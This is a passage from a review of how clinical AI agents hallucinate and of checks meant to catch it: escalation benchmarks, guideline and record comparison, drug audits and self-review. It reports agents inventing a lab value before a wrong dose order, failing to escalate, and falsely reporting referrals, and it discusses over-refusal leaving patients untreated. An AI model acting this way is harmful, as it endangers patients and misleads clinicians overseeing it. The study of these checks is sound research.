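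Qwen3.5-9B's 32% miss rate is also less alarming than it looks. In most of its misses, the model asked a question when it should have escalated, and Zheng and colleagues accept another action besides escalation in 20 of the 100 episodes. Their published scores imply that it missed only 13 or 14 of the 80 episodes in which escalation was the only acceptable action, or about 17%, which would still be too many for a ward.

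Some of the failures are clearly serious. Several models treated a 58-year-old smoker's chest tightness on exertion, a classic sign of heart disease, as a routine scheduling matter. In a case about replacing potassium, a new result of 5.9 mmol/L contradicted the morning's 3.1. Gemma-3-4B correctly described the danger in its stated reason, then declined the task with 95% confidence and alerted nobody. A reviewer has to compare the reasoning with the action that follows to catch this error, because the reasoning alone has little wrong with it.

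The warning in the prompt helped some models but harmed another. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations from 48% to 32% but raised Gemma-3-4B's from 36% to 48%, because Gemma asked for clarification more often and escalated less.

Zheng and colleagues looked for a level of stated confidence below which a case should go to a human, but the best threshold they found on the tuning episodes changed none of the models' decisions. This supports the earlier doubts about using an agent's confidence to trigger escalation.

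Better results came from a simple program that searches the text for phrases suggesting a conflict, a missing fact or a warning sign, and can overrule the model. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, while 7–17% of the episodes that did not call for escalation went to a human anyway. The gain depends on wording, however. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased 30 of the cues, for example by writing "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath", the program matched none of them. It also flagged "pharmacy, lot number" because that text contains "arm" followed by "numb".

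The models read a transcript, chose one action and used no tools, so they did not act as agents in the sense used here, despite the benchmark's name. Zheng and colleagues also switched off the thinking mode in the Qwen models. All five models have at most 9.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may escalate more reliably. One author wrote the reference answers, and no clinician checked them. The experiment is good evidence that a model can handle a routine case well and mishandle an altered version of it, but the percentages should not be applied to a deployed agent.

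### Cases revealed in stages

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case piece by piece, as a doctor would. Each case moves from a list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models could see the earlier conversation but had no web search or other retrieval.

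The paper's failure rate is the proportion of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. It often exceeded 80% for differential diagnosis and was lowest for the final diagnosis. The questions ask the model to select every option that applies, and one wrong or missing option makes the whole answer a failure. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would fail about 80% of such questions. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that most of the models' lists were useless, although Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, gave that impression when it announced that the models often fail to produce a workable list of possible diagnoses. Average accuracy, which evidently gives credit for partly correct answers, was between 81% and 90% for every model.

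Rao and colleagues also combine the five types of question into one score, called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy on each type as a corner of a five-sided figure, and divide its area by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅ in order around the figure, this works out as:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model with 90% accuracy on all five types scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. The score therefore separates models mainly because it multiplies accuracies together. It is meant to reward balance but does so only slightly. A model with 100% on four types and 50% on the fifth also averages 90% and scores 0.80, just 0.01 less than the balanced model.

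Models that their developers had optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. This agrees with the chain-of-thought result but is much weaker evidence for it. The reasoning models were mostly newer, and Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, so some of these models may not have been using their reasoning ability.

The amount of information and the type of question change together across the stages, so the experiment can't separate a shortage of information from the difficulty of listing every plausible disease. Rao and colleagues suggest that models settle on one answer too early. They could test this by asking the models for the same differential diagnosis again after all the results are in, or for a final diagnosis at the start. KlinikeBench comes closer to such a test by comparing conversations with complete summaries, and its results went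 in opposite directions for different models.

The design also protects a model from its own mistakes, because the next stage supplies the correct examination and test results whatever diseases the model lists. An agent that has to gather its own evidence may never order the test that would reveal a disease it left out, so the high accuracy on final diagnoses probably would not carry over to such an agent.

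### Which causes the experiments establish

The best-supported causes are those that researchers switched on and off while keeping the model and task the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowers hallucination on medical questions that have an answer. Warning models about false details makes them less likely to accept those details, but does not make the models safe. Training small models to reason before acting greatly increases invented tool calls, at least when the right tool is missing. Conflicting or late information can also make a model that had decided correctly fail to escalate, but researchers have so far seen this only in small models without tools.

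Other proposed causes are plausible but remain inferences. Errors in causal and temporal reasoning may lead to most medical hallucinations, medical training may make a model less reliable, and models may narrow down a diagnosis too soon. The evidence for each comes from classifying finished answers or from comparing groups that differ in several ways.

The claim that weak checking lets these errors become clinical actions has been tested even less. In these experiments, only Zheng and colleagues added a separate check to a model's decisions and measured the difference. Their check, a phrase-matching program, prevented many missed escalations, but it read the same text as the model and had no record to compare that text with.

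## Trials of checks against records, guidelines and fixed rules

Some checks use an outside source, such as a tool's specification, the patient's record, a clinical guideline, a list of withdrawn drugs or a fixed set of questions. They can catch an error that the agent and a second copy of the same model would both miss, as long as the source is right and covers the point in question. The phrase-matching program that Zheng and colleagues tested used no such source.

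### Checking the call and confirming the order

A tool's specification lists the fields that a call must contain and the values that each field accepts. A validating program sits between the agent and the tool and tests each call before sending it:

1. Every required field is present.
2. Each value has the right type, such as a number for a dose.
3. Each code appears in the relevant list, such as the hospital's laboratory codes.
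4. The patient identifier matches the chart that the clinician opened for the task.

If a test fails, the program returns the name of the faulty field to the agent. The first test would have stopped the missing-parameter calls in the CURE-Bench audit before they reached a tool, but the agent would still have had to supply the missing value.

When a FHIR server accepts an agent's new order, it returns an address for that order. A program can then confirm the order by reading it back from that address and comparing the patient, drug and dose with what the agent sent. It can also compare the agent's note with the confirmed orders, and hold any note that reports a referral for which no ServiceRequest exists. This would catch the false reports that are possible in MedAgentBench, which returns a success message without contacting the server.

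Both checks run on fixed code and need little computing, but measured results for clinical agents are scarce. The closest come from *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026), whose software checks the form of a model's output instead of its tool calls. It requires set fields, repairs broken JSON and rejects contradictory answers, such as a sentence marked as a hallucination but graded as well supported. Qwen3-14B produced correctly formatted output 70–80% of the time before full validation and almost always with it. After three failed attempts to resolve a contradiction, the software keeps the last answer and logs the problem. This is acceptable for screening documents, but stopping would be safer for a drug order.

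A well-formed call can still be wrong. The 20 mg rivaroxaban order passes all four tests, and reading it back would only confirm that the wrong dose is in the record. The third test might have helped earlier, when the agent searched with the wrong laboratory code. If the code didn't exist, the program would have rejected the search and returned an error instead of an empty result, but a valid code for a different blood test would have passed.

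### Splitting a text into claims

A program that compares an agent's writing with the record first has to split it into pieces that can be true or false on their own. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, give each claim four parts. For example, the sentence "He started metoprolol 50 mg daily on day 2, and his creatinine was 1.2 mg/dL at discharge" contains two claims:

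| Entity | Attribute | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol | Prescription | 50 mg daily | Day 2 |
| Creatinine | Laboratory value | 1.2 mg/dL | Discharge |

The program splits both the summary and the patient's record this way. For each claim in the summary, it finds the record claim with the most similar meaning and then applies a series of rules:

- **Negation:** one text says that the patient received antibiotics and the other says that he did not.
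- **Numbers:** the summary gives a creatinine of 1.2 and the record gives 2.1.
- **Time:** the summary says that a fever ended before discharge, but the record shows that it continued.
- **Exclusivity:** the summary describes a patient as on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same time.
- **Implication:** the summary mentions pneumonia but no antibiotics.
- **Presence:** the record contains an important treatment that the summary leaves out.

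A claim that breaks any rule gets the verdict "not supported". The comparison does not use a large language model, so the same two texts always produce the same verdict.

Zeba and colleagues tested the program on 3,786 claims from 104 discharge summaries, which a language model had written from the records of real intensive-care patients in Boston. Precision was 0.89 and recall 0.82. The safety implications depend on which verdict the scores treat as the target, because this recall means the program either missed 18% of unsupported claims or wrongly rejected 18% of supported ones.

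Two clinicians reviewed the summaries, which makes the grading more independent than in most of these trials. But clinicians also reviewed the extracted claims before the program used them, so the scores don't show how the program would perform without that review. On a sample annotated by hand, the splitting step recovered 92.9% of the claims. A summary contains about 36 claims, so at that rate two or three would get no verdict.

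The rules can also be wrong for a particular patient. The pneumonia rule would flag a correct summary of a viral pneumonia that doctors treated without antibiotics. If a patient has thirty creatinine measurements, the matching step may pick the wrong day's result, because similarity of meaning doesn't reliably distinguish dates. A true but irrelevant claim passes every rule. The presence rule is one of the few checks for omissions, but it covers only what the record contains, so it can't detect that nobody ordered a necessary test.

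### Comparing sentences with a graph of the record

CuraView checks discharge summaries one sentence at a time. A language model first turns the patient's record into a graph, a network in which diagnoses, drugs, test results and other entries are points and the relationships between them are links. For each sentence, the software retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and their immediate neighbours. A model then compares the sentence with this evidence and gives it one of four grades:

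| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record states it | The summary and the record list the same drug |
| E2 | The record supports it indirectly | The summary says diabetes; the record shows long-term metformin |
| E3 | The record contains no support | The summary mentions an appendectomy that appears nowhere |
| E4 | The record contradicts it | The summary says aspirin 325 mg; the record says 81 mg |

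Ye and colleagues used real emergency-department records but artificial errors. A language model rewrote some sentences to include seven kinds of mistakes, such as a changed diagnosis or dose. The test set had 1,103 sentences from 50 patients. A version of Qwen3-14B trained on similar errors found 90.9% of the contradictions, and it was correct 76.5% of the time when it flagged one.

The paper credits the graph with much of this success and reports a large lead over two simpler methods that retrieve or query the record's plain text. But that comparison also changes the model and gives it special training. Comparing the results for all errors side by side separates the effects of the graph, the model and the training.

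| Method | Model | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Qwen3-Plus | 83.9% | 51.6% |
| Questions and answers about the text | Qwen3-Plus | 85.0% | 50.2% |
| Graph | Qwen3-Plus | 83.3% | 54.4% |
| Graph | Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.9% | 80.8% |
| Graph | Qwen3-14B, trained on injected errors | 83.5% | 81.2% |

With the same model, adding the graph raised the share of flags that were correct by about 3 or 4 percentage points, but the checker found slightly fewer errors. Most of the lead therefore comes from the choice of model and its training. The graph can also introduce errors, because about 9% of its entries were still inaccurate after Ye and colleagues improved the instructions for building it.

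The labels come from the same error generator that produced the training data. In a sample that Ye and colleagues checked by hand, about 97% of the labels were right, so mislabelling is a minor problem. Real errors look different from generated ones, which is a greater concern. When the team ran the checker on summaries of 25 patients written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them for invented facts. This was the error type it had identified worst in the main test, with a score of 0.11 out of 1. No doctor reviewed the flags, so the 29% hallucination rate is weak evidence of how often Meditron hallucinates.

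Errors are also much rarer in practice than in the test. CuraView's generator rewrites 40% of sentences by default, but an earlier study cited by Ye and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in clinical summaries. If 40% of the test sentences contained errors and the checker worked equally well on real summaries, only about one in eleven of its flags would be correct at the 1.47% rate. In one false alarm from the paper, the checker flagged a correct statement that a patient had received intravenous fluids as unsupported because the record only implied it.

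The check costs only about $0.04 per patient through a commercial model. Building the graph took 42 seconds in one example, which is fine for screening summaries overnight but a noticeable wait before an urgent order. CuraView examines only the sentences in a summary, so it can't find omissions. It also missed the word "severe" when the generator added it to a description of chest pain, because the record had no measurement to contradict it.

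### Comparing each step with a guideline

A patient's record can confirm a creatinine value but not whether the agent drew the right conclusion from it. To check such conclusions, *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, a method that compares an agent's steps with published clinical guidelines and estimates the probability that its final diagnosis is correct.

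The theory uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. Under Bayes' rule, each step of a run changes the log-odds by an amount that depends on how typical the step is of runs that end in a correct diagnosis:

log-odds after step t = log-odds after step t−1 + ln(P(step t | correct) ÷ P(step t | wrong))

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier steps. Nobody can calculate them directly for a step that consists of free text, so GLEAN replaces the last term with a rating:

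1. A program finds guidelines whose titles match the agent's final diagnosis.
2. For each step, a model reads the history so far, the step and a guideline. It answers yes or no to whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The rating s is the probability the model gives to "yes", as a share of its total for "yes" and "no".
3. The program converts the ratings to log-odds and adds them up, halving the weight for each step further back from the last step, T:

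   S = Σ 0.5^(T−t) × ln(s_t ÷ (1 − s_t))

4. A formula turns the sum into a probability:

   p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(wS + b))

The numbers w and b correct for a model that is too confident or too cautious. Zhang and colleagues estimate them from 100 runs with known outcomes. Because 100 runs aren't enough to determine w and b exactly, GLEAN averages p over 2,000 plausible pairs of values.

Suppose an agent diagnoses diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, in four steps. The ratings below are invented.

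| Step | Rating s | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Physical examination | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Blood tests | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| CT scan | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Sum | | | | 2.58 |

If w is 0.6 and b is −0.5, the probability that the diagnosis is correct is about 74%. Without the correction (w = 1 and b = 0), it would be 93%. The result also depends on order, and the corrected probability would be 42% if the examination had scored 0.90 and the scan 0.30.

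The full version of GLEAN uses three guidelines and combines the average and the lowest rating at each step. If the probability is too close to 50%, GLEAN fetches one more guideline, plus two for competing diagnoses. It then lowers each rating according to how well the best competing guideline fits the same step.

#### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on agents that diagnosed real patients from a hospital database. The patients had diverticulitis, an inflamed gallbladder or an inflamed pancreas. The team used 2,000 runs from each of two small models, half of them with the correct diagnosis. The table covers the smaller model. AUROC is the chance that a correct run scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

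| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Model calls per case | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 16 runs | 0.837 | 0.189 | 78.3 | 135,200 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.857 | 0.155 | 4.7 | 22,100 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.914 | 0.118 | 14.0 | 78,000 |
| GLEAN, with extra checks when uncertain | 0.935 | 0.099 | 20.3 | 132,700 |

The guideline text accounts for much of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the guideline with an empty placeholder, AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.632. This is the clearest evidence among these trials that an outside source improves a check, because nothing else changed and the rating model was a copy of the agent's own model.

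The team also compared GLEAN with several other methods, including a simpler one that shows the rating model the whole run and one guideline and asks whether the diagnosis is correct. With one guideline, GLEAN did slightly worse than the simpler method on pancreatitis for both models. GLEAN did better than it with three guidelines, but the simpler method was never given three, so the value of rating each step separately is less certain than the value of the guidelines.

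The scores can also help choose between runs. When the larger model attempted each case 16 times and GLEAN picked the best run, accuracy rose from 59% to 78%. Choosing by agreement among the runs gave 70%. Using GLEAN to decide which single runs a doctor may skip reviewing would be riskier, because with three guidelines, 13% to 17% of diagnoses were wrong even in the highest-scoring half of runs.

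Three clinicians reviewed 50 runs with GLEAN's scores displayed and rated its overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. They did not review comparable runs without the scores, so the study does not show whether GLEAN helped them find more errors.

#### What a guideline misses

GLEAN rates the reasoning but estimates whether the diagnosis is correct, because its training labels record only whether the final diagnosis matched the patient's disease. A run that invented a blood result but still named the right disease therefore counts as a success when the parameters w and b are fitted.

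A guideline can also be out of date, as Zhang and colleagues warn, so an agent that correctly follows newer practice would get low ratings. A guideline that doesn't mention a step causes a similar problem, because the model is instructed to answer "no" unless the step is clearly supported and consistent with the guideline.

Patients with several diseases are even harder for GLEAN to assess because it selects guidelines for the main diagnosis. If that diagnosis is pancreatitis, treatment for the patient's heart failure may look unjustified. If both diseases explain the symptoms, the comparison with competing guidelines lowers the score for a correct diagnosis. The trial does not measure this problem because it counts only one of three diseases as the right answer for each patient.

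The probabilities may not carry over to another hospital or agent. When the larger model rated the smaller model's runs, its ratings still separated right from wrong diagnoses well, but the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy rose from about 6 to 12 percentage points. A hospital would need to label new runs whenever it changed the agent.

### Looking up withdrawn drugs

Some facts change after a model's training ends, such as whether a drug is still on the market. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, built a system that looks this up before giving an answer. It has five agents, all running on the same model with different instructions:

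1. A router decides whether a question is medical.
2. A clinical agent chooses a treatment.
3. An extractor reduces the answer to the name of the drug and the condition.
4. An auditor searches the web for regulatory notices about the drug and marks it safe or unsafe.
5. A chat agent answers questions that are not medical.

If the auditor marks a drug unsafe, the clinical agent tries again without it, up to three times. If no safe option remains, the system makes no recommendation.

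Osama and colleagues tested the system on 103 multiple-choice questions. In each one, the drug that best fits the condition has been withdrawn, banned or given a black box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. In one question, for example, that drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of heart risks.

| Model | Error rate alone | Error rate with audit | Chose the flagged drug alone | Chose it with audit |
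|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 99.0% | 37.9% | 97.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.1% | 38.8% | 92.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.2% | 40.8% | 76.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 35.9% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 99.0% | 35.9% | 84.5% | 26.2% |

The paper reports that errors fell by about 53%, which is close to the smallest drop in percentage points, the one for GPT-OSS-120B. As a share of the original errors, the drop was between 57% and 64%. The system still gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions by the paper's measure.

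That measure is questionable. On its own, GPT-OSS-120B chose the flagged drug for 76.7% of questions but had an error rate of 94.2%, so the scoring must have counted a different choice as an error in the other 17.5%. Either those other options were also unsafe, or the test penalised the model for choosing a safer drug.

The baseline was weak because the model working alone could not search and was instructed to end with "The correct option is" and a letter, while the full system could search and refuse to answer. A fairer comparison would give a single model a search tool and permission to refuse, which would show how much the separate auditor adds.

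The test also can't measure unnecessary refusals, because every question points to a flagged drug. A program that refused every question would have had an error rate of zero, but in a clinic, a system that often refused suitable drugs would leave patients untreated. Doctors properly prescribe many drugs that carry black box warnings, including rivaroxaban. An auditor that treated such a warning as a ban would reject rivaroxaban at any dose.

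Only the retry rule is deterministic, although Osama and colleagues describe the system that way. The verdict comes from a language model that reads search results, and the paper's example of a safe verdict gives the reason "No withdrawal status found." If a failed search leads to the same verdict, the auditor makes the same mistake as an agent that treats an empty result as information. This may explain some of the remaining errors, because 14% to 26% of calls to the agents did not produce a usable output.

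A few informal trials with commercial models show why retrieving a fact and acting on it need separate checks. GPT-5.3 retrieved the fact that rofecoxib had been withdrawn but recommended it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose bromfenac as an oral painkiller. Oral bromfenac has been withdrawn, but doctors still prescribe the drug as eye drops, so a check on its name alone would wrongly block those too.

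The audit adds delay, which Osama and colleagues acknowledge but do not measure. A question that uses all three retries needs 13 model calls and four searches instead of a single call.

### Blocking the diagnosis until the history is complete

The checks so far examine what the agent has written or done. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule meant to prevent an omission by stopping an agent from diagnosing too early. The rule comes from OLDCARTS, a checklist that doctors use to describe a symptom: onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or alleviating factors, radiation (whether the pain spreads), timing and severity.

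One agent plays a nurse and labels each question with the item it covers. A program ticks the item off when it detects the label. If the nurse tries to hand over with fewer than eight items ticked off, the program blocks the handover and lists the missing items. A second agent then makes the diagnosis. In the full version, it makes the diagnosis five times, and the software measures how much the answers differ.

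The team tested three versions on 150 cases adapted from US medical exam questions. A language model played the patient, and another model decided whether the diagnosis was correct.

| Version | Average items ticked, out of 8 | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No block, one diagnosis | 2.4 | 38.0% |
| Block, one diagnosis | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Block, five diagnoses | 6.7 | 49.3% |

The block made the agent ask more questions, but it got eight fewer cases right. That drop could be chance, so the safest reading is that the fuller history brought no measurable benefit. Srivastava and colleagues credit the full version's 11.3-point gain to the combination of a complete history and a check for uncertainty. But the uncertainty check only sends a warning to a supervising agent, which the team left out of the test, so the warning could not have changed any answers.

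The scoring is the more likely explanation. A case counted as correct if any of the pooled diagnoses matched the right one, so five attempts gave the agent more chances than one. The trial did not include a version with five diagnoses but without the block, which would have tested this.

The uncertainty score is also flawed because it treats a spread of diagnoses as disagreement, even though each attempt can list several. If all five attempts list the same three diseases, the formula gives the maximum score of 1 despite their complete agreement. The average score in the test was 0.93, far above the warning threshold of 0.5, so most cases would have triggered a warning.

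The block is also less strict than it sounds. The program ticks an item when the nurse asks about it, before the patient answers, so the item counts as complete even if the answer is "I don't know". After 15 turns, the case goes forward with whatever the agent has collected, which is why the average stays below eight. The checklist also covers only one symptom and omits allergies, current medicines and any second complaint. For a patient with several diseases, these could matter more than whether the pain spreads.

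A fixed checklist can still catch missing steps, but it has to suit the decision. The program should tick off an item only when a result or an answer has come back.

### The invented creatinine again

In the rivaroxaban case, most of these checks would let through the 20 mg order that the agent based on an invented creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL instead of the real 1.6.

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
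| Tool parameters | Passes the order; could stop the failed search only if the code did not exist |
| Order confirmation | Confirms that the 20 mg order is in the record |
| Claim-level comparison | Finds the error if it matches the claim to the right laboratory entry |
| Record graph | Reports a contradiction if the graph contains the 1.6, or a lack of support if it does not |
| Guideline | May give the invented step a low rating, which then has little effect |
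| Withdrawn-drug search | Passes the order, unless it mistakes the boxed warning for a ban |
| Symptom checklist | Passes, because it does not cover laboratory results |

The guideline check, GLEAN, would largely discount the error because it halves a rating's weight with each later step. The agent invented the value at step 6 and placed the order at step 12, when the rating for step 6 would have only 1/64 of the weight of the latest one. Even if the model were 99% sure that step 6 was wrong, the log-odds would fall by just 0.07. This weighting suits a diagnosis that becomes clearer with each test, but it is a poor choice when everything depends on one early number.

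The two checks that compare claims with the record would probably find the error, but as designed they would find it too late, because they read finished summaries and the agent wrote its note at step 13, after placing the order. To protect the patient, the hospital would have to make the agent list the inputs to its dose calculation and compare each one with the laboratory system before step 12. It would also have to exclude agents' notes from the reference record, so that later checks could not use the invented 0.9 as evidence.

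Checking an order against the record fails if the record is wrong. If the 0.9 had been another man's result, misfiled under this patient, every check in the table could have passed the order. A program could still compare the new value with the patient's earlier results and request a repeat test if the change was abrupt.

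## Trials of checks made by other models

Some steps in a clinical agent's work, such as judging whether a patient's risk of bleeding outweighs his risk of stroke, cannot be checked against a record entry or guideline passage. A language model can still check them. It may review its own answer, answer several times so software can measure the disagreement, score each step of the reasoning, or revise another model's work. These checks can handle almost any text, but the checking model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

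### Judging answers from memory

Most of these methods assume that a model can recognise a false medical statement. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 2,077 health questions from three collections. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, about three quarters of them under instructions to hallucinate. Three models then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. Thirty people with a health or medical degree and 30 laypeople judged a sample of 500 answers.

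The table gives each judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance on hallucinated and sound answers, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the same verdict. A perfect score is 1.

| Judge | HealthQA (from health articles) | LiveQA (from the public) | MedicationQA (about medicines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
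| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 did worse than the experts on every set and worse than laypeople on two of the three. The comparison with experts was uneven because they looked things up in references such as UpToDate and the website of Britain's National Health Service, while the models relied on memory. GPT-4 did best on answers that contradicted themselves, which a judge can spot without outside knowledge.

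The test also counts some merely unhelpful answers as hallucinations. One question asks what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum. The reply, "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you", counts as a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question. All three models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

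Agarwal and colleagues then asked the experts to explain their verdicts and added the explanations to the models' prompts. GPT-4's score rose by 7, 5 and 7 points on the three sets. On HealthQA, however, GPT-4 mostly just flagged more answers, whether or not they were hallucinated. If both tests had the same mix of answers, the published scores imply that GPT-4 caught just under half of the hallucinated answers without the explanations and wrongly flagged about one sound answer in eight. With them, it caught nearly all the hallucinated answers but also flagged almost three quarters of the sound ones. The gain on MedicationQA looks more genuine, because GPT-4's average accuracy across the two kinds of answer rose from 64% to 71%.

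This method doesn't save an expert any work, since the expert has to judge the answer before explaining the verdict. A hospital that already had the expert's verdict would do better to use it directly. On HealthQA, the experts scored 0.79, while GPT-4 scored 0.64 when given their explanations.

### Reviewing its own answer

A model is more likely to find its own mistakes when it can reread the source. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Med-HEAL* on 962 questions about real hospital discharge summaries, and included the summaries in the prompt.

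The first step was to collect past mistakes. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, answered all the questions, and GPT-4o compared those answers with reference answers that clinicians had verified. GPT-4o marked 348 of BioMistral's answers as wrong. For one question, according to the reference answer, a medication had caused a patient's thigh bone to break and surgeons had replaced the hip. BioMistral's answer described a fall and an operation to insert a nail.

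The researchers then tested five models, including BioMistral, on a procedure with four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The same model rereads the summary and its answer, and names the most important error. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it finds an error, software retrieves an example from the collection whose discharge summary is most similar. The model writes a new answer with its own criticism and the example in the prompt.
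4. The model compares the two answers and keeps the original if the new one has more errors.

For comparison, the models also answered with an example in the prompt but without reviewing their work. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

| Model | Question alone | With a past mistake and its correction | With self-review and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 49.7% | 50.8% |
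| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 92.0% | 93.4% |

Showing the models past hallucinations did not help by itself. Adding self-review eliminated about a third of Qwen2.5's errors and a fifth of DeepSeek's, but Llama and Qwen3 improved by only about a point. Liao and colleagues report significant improvements for DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and Llama. They think BioMistral failed because long discharge summaries filled most of its limited input and because it could not follow the instruction to criticise itself.

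The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's second set of results does not match the first. In that set, which corrects for GPT-4o's errors as a judge, DeepSeek gains 9.0 points, Qwen2.5 gains only 1.2, and BioMistral improves instead of getting worse. The correction cannot explain that reversal, because its formula never changes which of two scores is higher. The correction also relies on a sample of 100 answers, of which the human reviewers judged only 13 to be wrong.

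The trial did not include self-review without an example, so it is unclear whether the examples helped. The whole procedure took about three times as long as a single answer (17 seconds instead of 5 for Qwen2.5). That delay would be acceptable for most orders, but an agent that reviewed itself after each of 27 tool calls would be much slower.

Rereading also works only if the model has the evidence. In this test, the prompt always included the discharge summary, but an agent that never retrieved the relevant note would review its answer against the same incomplete evidence.

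### Measuring disagreement between answers

When a model doesn't know something, it may give different answers if asked several times. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning rather than wording. Software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains that two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. "She has a pulmonary embolism" and "she has a blood clot in her lung" would go together, but "she has a lung problem" would not, because it doesn't imply a clot.

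*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting hallucinations, gives the formula:

entropy = −Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model is asked ten times why a patient has chest pain, and it answers pulmonary embolism five times, pneumonia three times and heart failure twice. The entropy is −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers differed, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten were pneumonia, it would be zero, even if the patient had a pulmonary embolism.

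*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as depending solely on the model's own distribution of answers, so the method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. A low score therefore shows only that the model's answers are consistent. A high score can also be a false alarm. If two antibiotics suit an infection equally well, a model that alternates between them will get a high score even though both answers are right.

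A long clinical note may contain dozens of statements, and the model's certainty may vary from one to the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* adapts the method to check one claim at a time. The adapted method generates 25 responses to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. It treats the claim as more doubtful the more evenly the responses divide.

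*VIHD* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to questions about medical images. The model answers each question several times with the full image and several times with some visual information hidden, and the software calculates the entropy from both sets of answers combined. Hiding information should have little effect on the answer to a general question, such as whether the image is an X-ray, but may change the answer to a question about a small detail. The combined entropy therefore gives some information about how much the answer depends on the image, which ordinary semantic entropy does not.

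The best medical evidence for this family of methods comes from the trial of GLEAN, the guideline-based check. Measuring agreement among 16 runs separated correct from incorrect diagnoses almost as well as GLEAN with a single guideline, but required far more model calls.

For an agent, the result also depends on where the repeated runs start. In the rivaroxaban case, the agent invented a creatinine of 0.9 at step 6. If the software reran the agent ten times from that step, the invented values would probably vary, and some runs might order 15 mg instead of 20 mg. If the reruns started at step 10, the history would already contain the 0.9, so every run that applied the label correctly would order 20 mg, and the entropy would be zero. To catch the error, the software has to rerun the steps that produced the inputs as well as the final decision.

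### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A *process reward model* is trained to read a question and a chain of reasoning, and to give each step a probability of being correct. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for medicine in *MedPRMBench*, using the training objective of an earlier model, Med-PRM (2025).

The training needs examples of good and bad steps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues produced them in four stages:

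1. They took medical questions and case reports with correct reasoning, which either an expert or a model had written.
2. Language models rewrote each chain to insert up to three of 14 types of error, such as an invented finding, an altered number or a missing safety check.
3. A program compared the two versions to find the steps that had changed.
4. A team of 86 physicians reviewed and corrected the labels.

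The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to mark every step in a chain of reasoning with a plus or a minus, using 6,870 questions that each had a correct and a corrupted chain.

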